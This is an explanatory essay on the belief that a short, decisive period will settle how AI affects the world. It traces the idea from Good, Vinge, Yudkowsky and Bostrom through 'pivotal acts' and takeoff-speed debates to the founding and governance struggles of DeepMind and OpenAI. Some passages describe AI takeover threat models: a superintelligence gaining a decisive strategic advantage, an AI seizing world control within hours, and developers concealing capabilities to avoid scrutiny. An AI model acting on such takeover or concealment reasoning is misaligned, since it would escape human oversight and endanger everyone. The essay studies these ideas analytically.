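# How belief in a single decisive moment shaped the founding and strategy of AI labs

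## What the belief says and where it came from

The decisive-moment belief is that one short period, and largely whoever leads during it, will determine how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the world. Many founders of the companies that train the most capable AI models, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, held some version of it. It grew out of a small literature, mostly from the 1960s to the 2010s, on what might happen once machines match people at most intellectual work. Researchers now call that stage artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person at nearly all such work.

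The belief can give a careful group a reason to hurry, if the outcome depends on who arrives first, and also a reason to slow down, if the outcome depends on how the first arrival behaves. It remains an open question whether the belief made dangerous racing between labs more or less likely, or merely accompanied a race that had other causes.

### Five claims

The belief in a single decisive moment combines five predictions, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

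1. AI will come to do the work of improving AI. The usual term is recursive self-improvement: systems help to build better systems, which then do the same. Without it, progress stays tied to the number of human researchers and the money behind them, and a lead in AI resembles a lead in aircraft or medicines.
2. Progress will then be fast. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, the "takeoff", will last days to months. If it lasts years, rivals can see what is coming and copy it, governments have time to act, and the strongest systems arrive in a world that weaker ones have already changed.
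3. A small lead will become a huge one. If ideas leak, or if everybody can rent the same tools, the whole field surges together and several very powerful parties emerge.
4. The leader can make the lead permanent. Otherwise the moment matters but passes, much as the American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted only from 1945 to 1949.
5. So the leader's values and care decide the outcome. This can be false even when everything above it is true. Builders who cannot control their system leave the outcome to the machine's goals, and a government that seizes the project replaces the founders' values with its own.

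Much of the argument is about whether self-improvement would be fast, because recursion alone does not guarantee a fast takeoff. In a toy model, a system's ability, I, grows at a rate proportional to I^k, where k measures how strongly gains in ability contribute to further gains. If k equals 1, the doubling time stays constant, so growth is fast only if the doubling time was short to begin with. If k exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If k is below 1, each takes longer, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the system's ability to find them.

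In *Superintelligence 7*, an instalment of an online reading group, Grace (2014) illustrated the same puzzle with money. People invest money to get more money, and the result is steady exponential growth, so why expect an explosion from intelligence? One participant replied that a mind working on its own architecture is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would look explosive to someone from a premodern society.

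### What a six-month lead is worth

In the simplest case, a small lead turns into a huge one when capability doubles quickly enough. Suppose two projects are on the same growth curve, with one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every T months and the lead is L months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). With a doubling every twelve months, that factor is 2^(1/2), or about 1.4, and the rival can still compete. With a doubling every two weeks, the same six-month lead spans thirteen doublings, so the factor is 2^13, or about 8,000.

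The calculation assumes that both sides grow at the same rate, so that the laggard reaches any given level exactly six months after the leader. In practice, the lead may lengthen or shorten. A leader that keeps its best systems to itself and uses them for research will grow faster than the laggard, and the gap will widen further. A laggard that hires the leader's staff, reads its papers or steals its model shortens the lead, and when capability doubles every two weeks, each two weeks of lead lost halves the leader's advantage. A leader that voluntarily stops for two weeks of safety tests loses about 3 percent of its advantage in the slow case and half of it in the fast one.

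### From Good to Bostrom

The parts of this belief appeared in writing at different times. The oldest is the idea that machines will improve machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, reports that in 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. It dates the first description of an intelligence explosion to 1959, in the work of I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime colleague of Turing.

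Good gave the idea its lasting form in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Quotations of the passage, including Gizmodo's, often omit the condition he attached, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. The passage concerns the first such machine and doesn't mention rival teams or one team's lead over another.

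Vinge (1993) added competition to the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He said the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved, and the human era might end a month or two later, or even a day or two later. He did not think governments could prevent this, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

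Vinge had already expressed most of the later worry about racing, but no human wins the race he described. He thought a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He thought people could choose only the starting conditions, which he compared to the small things that can trigger an avalanche.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, made those starting conditions the focus of the Singularity Institute, which he co-founded in 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. They did not claim to know when the explosion would come or whether it would go well.

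Yudkowsky added the idea that the explosion could be local. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he started from Good's paragraph, treated the explosion as a problem of returns on reinvested thinking, and gave a section to whether it would happen in one place or across many, leaning towards one. Haggstrom (2013) summarises him as taking seriously a spiral in which an AI becomes able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. On that timescale, rivals and regulators would have no time to respond and nobody would get a second attempt, so the outcome would depend on what the builders put into the system at the start.

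The language for describing a permanent outcome came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else. All of them can solve global coordination problems, which appeals to anyone who fears arms races. Bostrom acknowledged the drawback that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to lose its people to, fall behind or learn from, as a badly run state may.

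He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. For example, an agency that gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology could form one by using that lead to stop others from catching up. Surveillance and similar tools might then keep the singleton in place forever.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that the first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for complete world domination, and could then form a singleton. How much superiority this takes depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

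Grace's reading group considered an estimate that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That gain is measured from the team's own starting point and set against the whole world economy, whereas the 8,000-fold advantage in the example above compares the leader with the runner-up. A lab could be thousands of times ahead of every other lab and still have to turn its cleverness into factories, weapons or money.

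Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, noted that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant thought this standard was too high, since a project might only need to overpower armies or steal faster than the world economy grows. Christiano found the theft implausible because he thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with robbing everyone else. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

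The nearest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly, and people disagree about whether it was decisive. One member of the reading group thought that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities and quickly replenishing its few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third recalled Bostrom's point that a government offered even odds of hegemony or destruction would probably decline, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on Bostrom's chapter, likewise attributes American restraint to human considerations that might not hold back a dominant AI. So the claim that a leader can make its lead permanent also assumes that the leader would try. The most relevant point for a laboratory is Grace's,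 that the United States was a large fraction of the world and a small group would have found the same route much harder.

### The pivotal act

If a careful project did get that far ahead, it would still have to decide how to use its lead. MIRI proposed that it do one limited thing and then stop.

Yudkowsky's term was "pivotal act". His definition, now on the forum LessWrong, covers actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. He deliberately kept it narrow so that researchers could not apply it to anything vaguely helpful. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but would not count. In one of his examples, people use a restricted AI to scan fifty human researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. This does not save the world by itself, but it gives those researchers about 27 years per calendar day to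 work out how to make AI safe, with no rival close behind. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the definition dates from 2015 and the term spread only after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. In most strategic discussion it now means one action, taken with powerful AI, that ends the danger of others building unsafe AI.

The fullest statement of the strategy is in a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017), which reasons backwards from a good long-run future. Anyone who rushes to fix a particular idea of the best future is likely to get it catastrophically wrong, so humanity needs a long stable period to think. Before that, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI threatens an existential catastrophe. This requires some new technology, which MIRI expected to come soonest from an AGI working on a small set of concrete engineering tasks. The system should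 have only the abilities those tasks require, because each further ability makes it harder to align with its builders' intentions. The builders need tight security, unpublished research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, and "a large enough lead" to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions.

This version of the decisive moment is modest in that the winner buys time for everyone and does not get to design the future. It is also demanding, because success depends on the right project being ahead by a margin. MIRI presented this as the most likely path to a good outcome and was not trying to build AGI itself, but anyone who believed their own project was the right one could take it as a reason to get ahead.

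Critics objected to the word "act". *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity needs a large change of course but objects to getting all of it from a single person, institution or AI system. It argues that an institution's willingness to carry out such an act has bad side effects, which might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* objected that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic changes. A defender of the idea answered that AGI has no precedent, and that people relying on a rule of thumb about complex systems would get no warning of an exception. The critic replied that engineers make nuclear power stations safe mainly through layers of defence. Heroic interventions can sometimes avert a disaster there, the critic allowed, but a pivotal act was probably not necessary for a good outcome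 with AI, or even a common feature of the paths that lead to one. The novelty of AGI is a reason to distrust the rule of thumb, but it does not by itself show that safety has to come from a single act.

### Hanson, Christiano and the case for a gradual change

The economist Robin Hanson debated the idea with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008, and MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. Hanson also expected dramatic change, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about where it would happen. As Haggstrom describes it, Hanson expected people to learn how to run human brains as software, which would make minds cheap to copy and quickly transform the labour market and the whole economy.

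The case for Hanson's side is economic. Ability in the real world depends on a vast number of separate tools, skills and facts, and every group gets nearly all of what it uses from others, by buying, licensing, hiring or copying. A project that found a better way to build AI would still need other people's chips, data and software, and it might well earn more by selling access than by keeping the method to itself. Under these conditions, growth could speed up enormously without leaving anyone in charge. Grace added that until a project's own efforts become the main source of its progress, most of its improvement comes from outside, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. An economist writing on Econlib sided with Hanson, expecting any superintelligence to arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, without a "dramatic first-mover advantage". If this is right, the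 belief in a decisive moment is false even if AI can improve AI quickly.

In a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that the change would be gradual. His basic argument was that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect. So before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, many people will have AI that is merely very powerful, and it will already have transformed the economy and the military balance. The argument also applies to self-improvement, since the worse systems will improve themselves too, only more slowly. He acknowledged nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception.

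Christiano made the prediction testable by specifying that world output will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the roughly 3 percent he took as the starting point. The speed matters to the belief because it affects what the world is like when AGI arrives. In a fast takeoff, the leader faces institutions much like those of 2018, whereas in Christiano's version rivals and governments already have powerful AI.

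In his line-by-line reply in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky granted that there would always be a precursor but denied that its impact would be proportionate to its capability. Chimpanzees, by his estimate, have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech", but they have had far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the planet. He asked where to find the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's value. The first nuclear reactor had an almost-critical predecessor only an hour earlier. He also argued that regulation would keep weaker systems from changing much, because designing a vaccine in an hour helps little when approval takes most of the time. He mainly expected the economy to grow at about 5 percent a year until it abruptly ended.

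Christiano's post addressed the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, so usefulness could jump when humans appeared, whereas AI companies work on usefulness directly and will tend to improve it step by step. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Yudkowsky's examples show that a small technical difference can have a large effect, but not that it will in this case, and Christiano was claiming only a tendency. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third.

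A runaway winner is also possible in a slow takeoff, because the leader's advantage depends on the length of its lead relative to the doubling time. If capability doubles every three months, a two-year lead gives a 256-fold advantage (2^8), even in a takeoff that lasts for years. Daniel Kokotajlo defended this possibility in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*.

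### Winning a market and winning the world

People in the AI business also use "winner takes all" in a more ordinary, commercial sense, meaning that the first company with a good enough product locks in a market. Its users bring revenue and data that help it build better models, and customers who have built their work around its product find it hard to switch. None of this requires AI that improves itself. The winner makes a profit but is still subject to courts and regulators, and a latecomer can take the market away, as Google did from earlier search engines. In the strategic version, the winner gains control over what happens to everyone, and nobody else has the power to take that control back.

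The two versions imply different conduct. A company that wants a market gains by releasing early and advertising its strength, while a project that expects a decisive strategic advantage has reason to keep quiet. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, the developers bide their time because showing what their system can do would attract unwelcome attention. In practice the two motives are hard to tell apart, because a lab that believes computing power will decide the future needs customers or investors to pay for it, and a single product launch can serve both. Walker observed that the public seems relatively comfortable with digital monopolies, so a commercial lead could grow into a strategic one without causing much alarm. Haste is therefore weak evidence of what a founder believed, since someone who had never heard of Good or Bostrom, but had watched what happened in web search, would have hurried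 too.

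## DeepMind and the plan for one safe project

DeepMind was the first of today's leading labs whose founders started from the strategic version of the belief. Demis Hassabis founded it in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video-game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg, a New Zealander already preoccupied with AGI. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography written with unusual access to Hassabis, places their meeting around a 2009 lecture on the dangers of superintelligence. Hassabis had known Suleyman since their school years.

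*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a history based on interviews with more than 80 people, reports that all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky. The founders concluded that their grasp of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. That conclusion doesn't follow from the risks alone, because someone who thinks a technology may be catastrophic could also campaign against it, or study it without building it. Suleyman later told the same reporters that he saw no contradiction, because the benefits were huge and the aim was to "mitigate the downsides", not to stop or pause.

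### One project, with nobody to outrun

Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to grow explosively. In a talk that was fairly dry for the event, he argued that researchers should borrow the brain's general methods of processing information instead of writing out rules by hand or copying the brain's wiring. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 magazine history, describes the lecture as a pretext. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the conference.

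Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so he opened with the balance between the bishop and the knight and saved his business pitch for a second meeting. Thiel and his fund later supplied £1.4 million of the roughly £2 million that DeepMind raised. Thiel was an odd patron for a cautious project, because he had said at the previous year's summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

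Mallaby judges that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a singleton offered the best chance of safe AI. Here "singleton" has a narrower meaning than Bostrom's. It refers to a single project that builds AGI on everyone's behalf, and leaves open who governs the world afterwards. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Mallaby traces this idea to the Manhattan Project's secret town in New Mexico and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy whom the military trains to win a war against aliens. The idea came up in conversation occasionally over the years, which suggests it was more a guiding hope than a worked-out plan.

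The hope was logical because a lab with no close rival can pause for tests whenever its researchers are worried, without losing part of its lead. A rival is also less likely to appear if the best people all work in one place. But the Manhattan Project had a wartime government behind it that could impose secrecy and spend almost without limit. DeepMind, working from an attic in Bloomsbury, had no such backing. It could bring the field together only by hiring people or persuading them, and both depended on others believing that this was the right project to join.

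### What Google agreed to

Hiring soon became very expensive. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor whose neural network had just surprised the field, auctioned himself and two students. DeepMind bid but dropped out early, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that the company would stay independent, which he thought was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. According to Metz and colleagues, the arrival of such buyers convinced him he had to sell.

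Other accounts make the sale look less forced. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched a business in which games would pay for research. Money was tighter in Mallaby's version. Thiel had declined to invest further by late 2012, Hassabis disliked fundraising, and Google could credibly promise the computing power he needed. The accounts are compatible because a modest independent lab could probably have survived, but income from games could not have supported a lab that meant to hold most of the world's best researchers.

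Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did. They turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept their conditions and, in Mallaby's telling, because Hassabis found that Zuckerberg did not rank AI above virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had put several million dollars into DeepMind to monitor the technology, tried to organise a counter-bid. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) describes an hour-long call that Musk and the investor Luke Nosek made to Hassabis from a party in Los Angeles. Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page. Google completed the purchase in January 2014. It has never disclosed the price, but estimates range from $500 million to $650 million.

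The founders had insisted that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Hodson reports that the two companies signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior London barristers. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, once it existed, under the control of an Ethics Board so that Google could not simply take it. One of Hodson's sources considered this solid legal protection.

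On paper, that was a remarkable concession from a company paying hundreds of millions of dollars, but it had weaknesses. The companies never published the board's membership. Another of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on it, which would make it a check on Google but hardly on DeepMind, and so no reassurance to a rival who feared that Hassabis himself might misuse AGI. The reported terms also covered only AGI, leaving Google free to use any system developed before it. If progress was gradual, those earlier systems would include most of the valuable and possibly dangerous ones.

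### An afternoon at SpaceX

The ethics board first met on August 14, 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk was a member, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman was too, or at least attended as a guest. Musk and Page had fallen out at a party a few weeks earlier over whether it would matter if machines replaced people, so Musk was already convinced that DeepMind's owner could not be trusted with what DeepMind built.

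Hassabis and his colleagues laid out their plans. Within four months Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a lab set up as a counterweight to Google. R&D World records no second meeting of the council. In Mallaby's account, believers in the singleton saw the founding of OpenAI as the biblical Fall. Hassabis also believed that Musk and Hoffman, whom he had invited in good faith, had used what they heard to double-cross him.

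Musk's motives are hard to separate. Mallaby stresses wounded pride. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind, Hassabis had chosen Google, and Musk was still bitter a year later. Metz and colleagues give weight to both his anger at losing the company and his conviction that Page's optimism was dangerously wrong. But the plan had a problem regardless of Musk's temperament. To supervise a lab like DeepMind, a board needed people who understood the technology, believed in its importance and had enough standing to resist Google. Few such people existed in 2015, and several of them could afford to start their own lab. A briefing meant to win their trust also showed them how far ahead DeepMind was.

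Belief in a single decisive moment made it harder to accept somebody else's lead, which people can tolerate if they expect AI to be one important industry among many. Anyone who expects the leader to settle the future for everyone will want very strong guarantees before standing aside, and a seat on a private advisory board is a weak guarantee.

### Project Mario

The same summer, Google announced that it would reorganise under a holding company, Alphabet, with room for semi-independent businesses. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of them. The negotiations, known as Project Mario, ran from 2015 to 2019, and Mallaby gives the fullest account of them.

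One design gave DeepMind a nine-seat "3-3-3" board, with three seats each for DeepMind, its parent and independent outsiders. If such a board decided by simple majority, neither company could win a vote without at least two of the outsiders. The design was attractive because it took the final say away from Google without giving it to Hassabis. But it depended on finding three people whom both sides trusted and who had no stake in the result, and the SpaceX meeting had recently shown how hard that was.

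A more ambitious design would have turned DeepMind into a "global interest company", with duties to the world as well as to its shareholder. No existing legal form quite fitted the idea, so the lawyers had to work out who could enforce those duties and what Alphabet would still own. The founders also sought outside money to strengthen their negotiating position, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion. He had attended the SpaceX meeting as an overseer but then backed a competitor. Now he was offering to finance DeepMind's independence, so he was not the disinterested outsider that a 3-3-3 board required.

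Hoffman's billion dollars would have covered DeepMind's losses for less than three years at the 2017 rate. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million that year, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Costs then climbed, and in the five years to 2024 DeepMind used more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital for operating expenses, or nearly $2 billion a year. The talks with Alphabet produced a term sheet, a preliminary outline of a deal, for $15 billion, but even that would have covered less than eight years at the later rate of spending.

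People who worked at DeepMind have independently confirmed the general course of events, though not every figure. Three of them recalled a 2017 retreat in Scotland where the leaders told staff they planned to break away from Google. Others described the resistance in California, where Ruth Porat, then Alphabet's finance chief, and other executives argued that AI was too strategic to let go. The executives also pointed out that DeepMind's only customer was Google, while Waymo, the self-driving car business that Alphabet had made a separate company, could expect many.

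Google never gave up control, and the talks collapsed. The founders' argument for special governance, that AGI would be the most important technology ever made, worked against them. It gave an owner who believed it every reason to keep control, while one who didn't had no reason to pay for an elaborate new kind of company. Page was sympathetic to DeepMind, and Hassabis had leverage because researchers loyal to him might have left with him. But a shareholder, much like a rival, could not be expected to fund years of research and then let a board decide whether it could use the results.

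A smaller experiment in oversight was failing over the same years. In 2016 Suleyman set up DeepMind Health, which worked with British hospitals, and appointed an Independent Review Panel to oversee it. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to supervision. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged. In November 2018 Google absorbed the health unit with three days' notice to the hospitals, and the panel had no vote on the change of ownership. Suleyman had promised two years earlier that patient data would never be linked to Google's products or services,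 and DeepMind maintained that no contract would move without the hospitals' consent.

Hassabis also had a chance to share the singleton. Around 2019, according to four people who knew of the episode, OpenAI's leaders proposed that whichever lab came close to AGI should tell the other, and that the two teams should then work together so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to continue alone. He may have doubted that OpenAI would keep its word, and after 2015 he had reason to. Still, people who know him say he thinks he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. His rivals thought the same of themselves, and nearly everyone involved preferred one careful project to a race only if the project was their own.

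### A seat at the table

Hassabis eventually concluded that safety depends on having responsible people involved when decisions are made, not on governance structures. He told Mallaby this after trying to build such structures for more than a decade, and their history gives him some support. The ethics board lost two of its participants to a competitor, and the health panel could not protect the unit it oversaw. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had the formal power that DeepMind's overseers lacked, tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 but gave way within five days under pressure from investors and staff.

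For a while, Hassabis's own career was even better evidence. In April 2023, after ChatGPT alarmed Google, the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put him in charge. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind published, he presented the merger as a way to speed up progress and to develop more capable systems safely. He had failed to take his lab out of Google, but he now ran nearly all of the company's AI research, and he would have had no say over it if he had left in 2017.

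The later record is worse for Hassabis, above all on the ban on military use, one of the two conditions the founders set when they sold DeepMind in 2014. After a revolt by its employees, Google publicly promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it deleted that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the deal, and DeepMind staff in London began a union drive (Nolan 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive throughout, and whatever remained of the 2014 terms did not prevent the contract.

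In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), then a safety researcher at the lab, describes sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that would have limited military use. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who had done nothing with it by the time Google signed. Turner then resigned. This is one participant's account, and Turner concedes that readers cannot check its descriptions of private conversations. It does not rule out that Hassabis objected in private. If he did, he had a say in the decision but failed to change it.

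Anthropic faced the same demand and refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. So a lab could say no, despite the consequences, if the people who wanted to say no also controlled the company. Project Mario had been meant to secure roughly that kind of control. A 3-3-3 board might still have approved the contract, since three Google votes and two pliable outsiders would have been enough. But Anthropic's refusal suggests that Hassabis's contrast between structures and people is too sharp, because a structure largely determines whose objections are binding.

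Personal influence also lasts only as long as the person keeps the post. On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, without the title of chief executive, and reports directly to Google's head, Sundar Pichai. Engineers told Nolan that the change moved power to California and reduced the lab's independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to "help influence what is to come". He was giving up day-to-day control at about the stage for which he had once imagined the secluded research centre.

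## OpenAI and the fear that a rival would win everything

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. He wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became an exhibit in Musk's later lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full.

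### From "nobody can stop it" to "build it"

Altman's argument is very short, and it needs more premises than he wrote down. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AI.
2. Whoever builds it first will have an outsized say in what happens afterwards.
3. Google will probably be first if nobody else tries, and that would be worse than a win for a well-meaning group.
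4. A new group has a real chance of getting there before Google.
5. Trying will not make the outcome worse, for example by making Google hurry.

Altman left the second premise, the decisive-moment belief, unstated, presumably because he expected Musk to share it. The argument fails without it. Nobody could have stopped the aeroplane either, but it made little difference in the long run which inventors flew first. The third premise also depends on the belief, since plenty of people disliked Google's power in 2015 without concluding that they needed a Manhattan Project. The first premise, that AI could not be stopped, does not depend on it. Vinge had made the same claim in 1993, and people make it about ordinary inventions.

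Altman offered some support for the fourth premise, which was that he could probably recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world and that the researchers earn what they might at a successful start-up. He offered no support for the fifth premise. He also moved quickly from "nobody can stop it" to "we should build it", although people who cannot stop a technology may still be able to slow or regulate it. He promised to obey all regulation and support it aggressively, but a month later he suggested holding back a public letter on regulation until the new lab was under way.

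Hassabis had also drawn on the Manhattan Project, but for its seclusion, while Altman drew on its goal of getting the bomb before Germany did.

### Larry Page and the "one mind"

Musk already distrusted Google co-founder Larry Page. In April 2026 he testified that he had once asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as the AI survived. Musk said that when he called this insane, Page called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes him telling the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He said he had looked for the opposite of Google and arrived at an open-source nonprofit.

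The dates make this a doubtful origin story. Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. By then Altman had made his proposal, and on June 24 Musk had answered a more detailed version with "Agree on all". If that is right, the insult can only have hardened a decision Musk was already making. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, in an extract published by TIME, puts the quarrel at his 2013 birthday party instead. That would help explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind soon afterwards, but it leaves a gap of two years before OpenAI. The two men may well have had the argument more than once, since Isaacson describes Musk raising the subject almost obsessively when he stayed at Page's house. Their friendship lasted until Musk hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, for the new lab. According to Musk, Page never spoke to him again.

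Page's opinion mattered to Musk because Musk did not see AI as one product among many. He believed that Google had all the money, all the computers and all the talent, according to his testimony reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the leader's values would decide what happened to everyone, it mattered a great deal whether the likely leader minded human extinction.

After the launch, Musk's fear focused on DeepMind. In February 2016 he estimated that its chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. A few days later, while discussing what to pay recruits, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* cites this message as a sign of how much he disliked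 DeepMind.

The phrase equates Hassabis's hope for a single project with a plan for a single ruler. If the first AGI confers a permanent advantage, the head of the only project could become that ruler simply by keeping control of the AGI. DeepMind's contract with Google was an attempt to prevent this, but Musk had attended the ethics board's meeting at SpaceX and evidently was not reassured.

### Giving it to everyone

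The founders' first remedy was to spread AI so widely that nobody could control all of it. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that some people wanted many AIs and others wanted a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman told Levy that AI should be freely available to everyone rather than exist as one entity a million times more powerful than any human. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* quotes both answers. Greg Brockman, who left the payments company Stripe to help found the lab, said a few months later that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check.

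This is a respectable idea, much like the balance of power between states. But Altman had combined it with another aim. In June 2015 he had told Musk that the lab should aim to build "the first general AI" and then use it to give individuals more power, which he called the distributed version of the future. A lab that means to give the first AGI to everyone must at first be the only one that has it, and until it hands the system over, it is in the position that OpenAI did not want Google to be in.

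That interval matters more the faster the takeoff. Suppose the lab tests its AGI for three months before releasing it, while continuing to improve its own copy. If capability doubles once a year, the lab is about 19 percent ahead of the public on the day of release, and the balance of power could work, but if capability doubles every two weeks, the lab's copy is about ninety times as capable as the public's. The lab could shorten the gap by skipping the tests, but it would then be releasing an untested AGI to everybody. People also need computers to run the AGI, and Google had far more of those than any of the recipients.

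Distributing AI widely works best if progress is gradual, but then many groups would have had similar systems anyway, and a Google victory would have been less frightening. In a fast takeoff, it works only if the leader voluntarily gives up a decisive advantage. Sutskever conceded part of this within weeks of OpenAI's launch, when he agreed that the lab should become less open as AGI approached.

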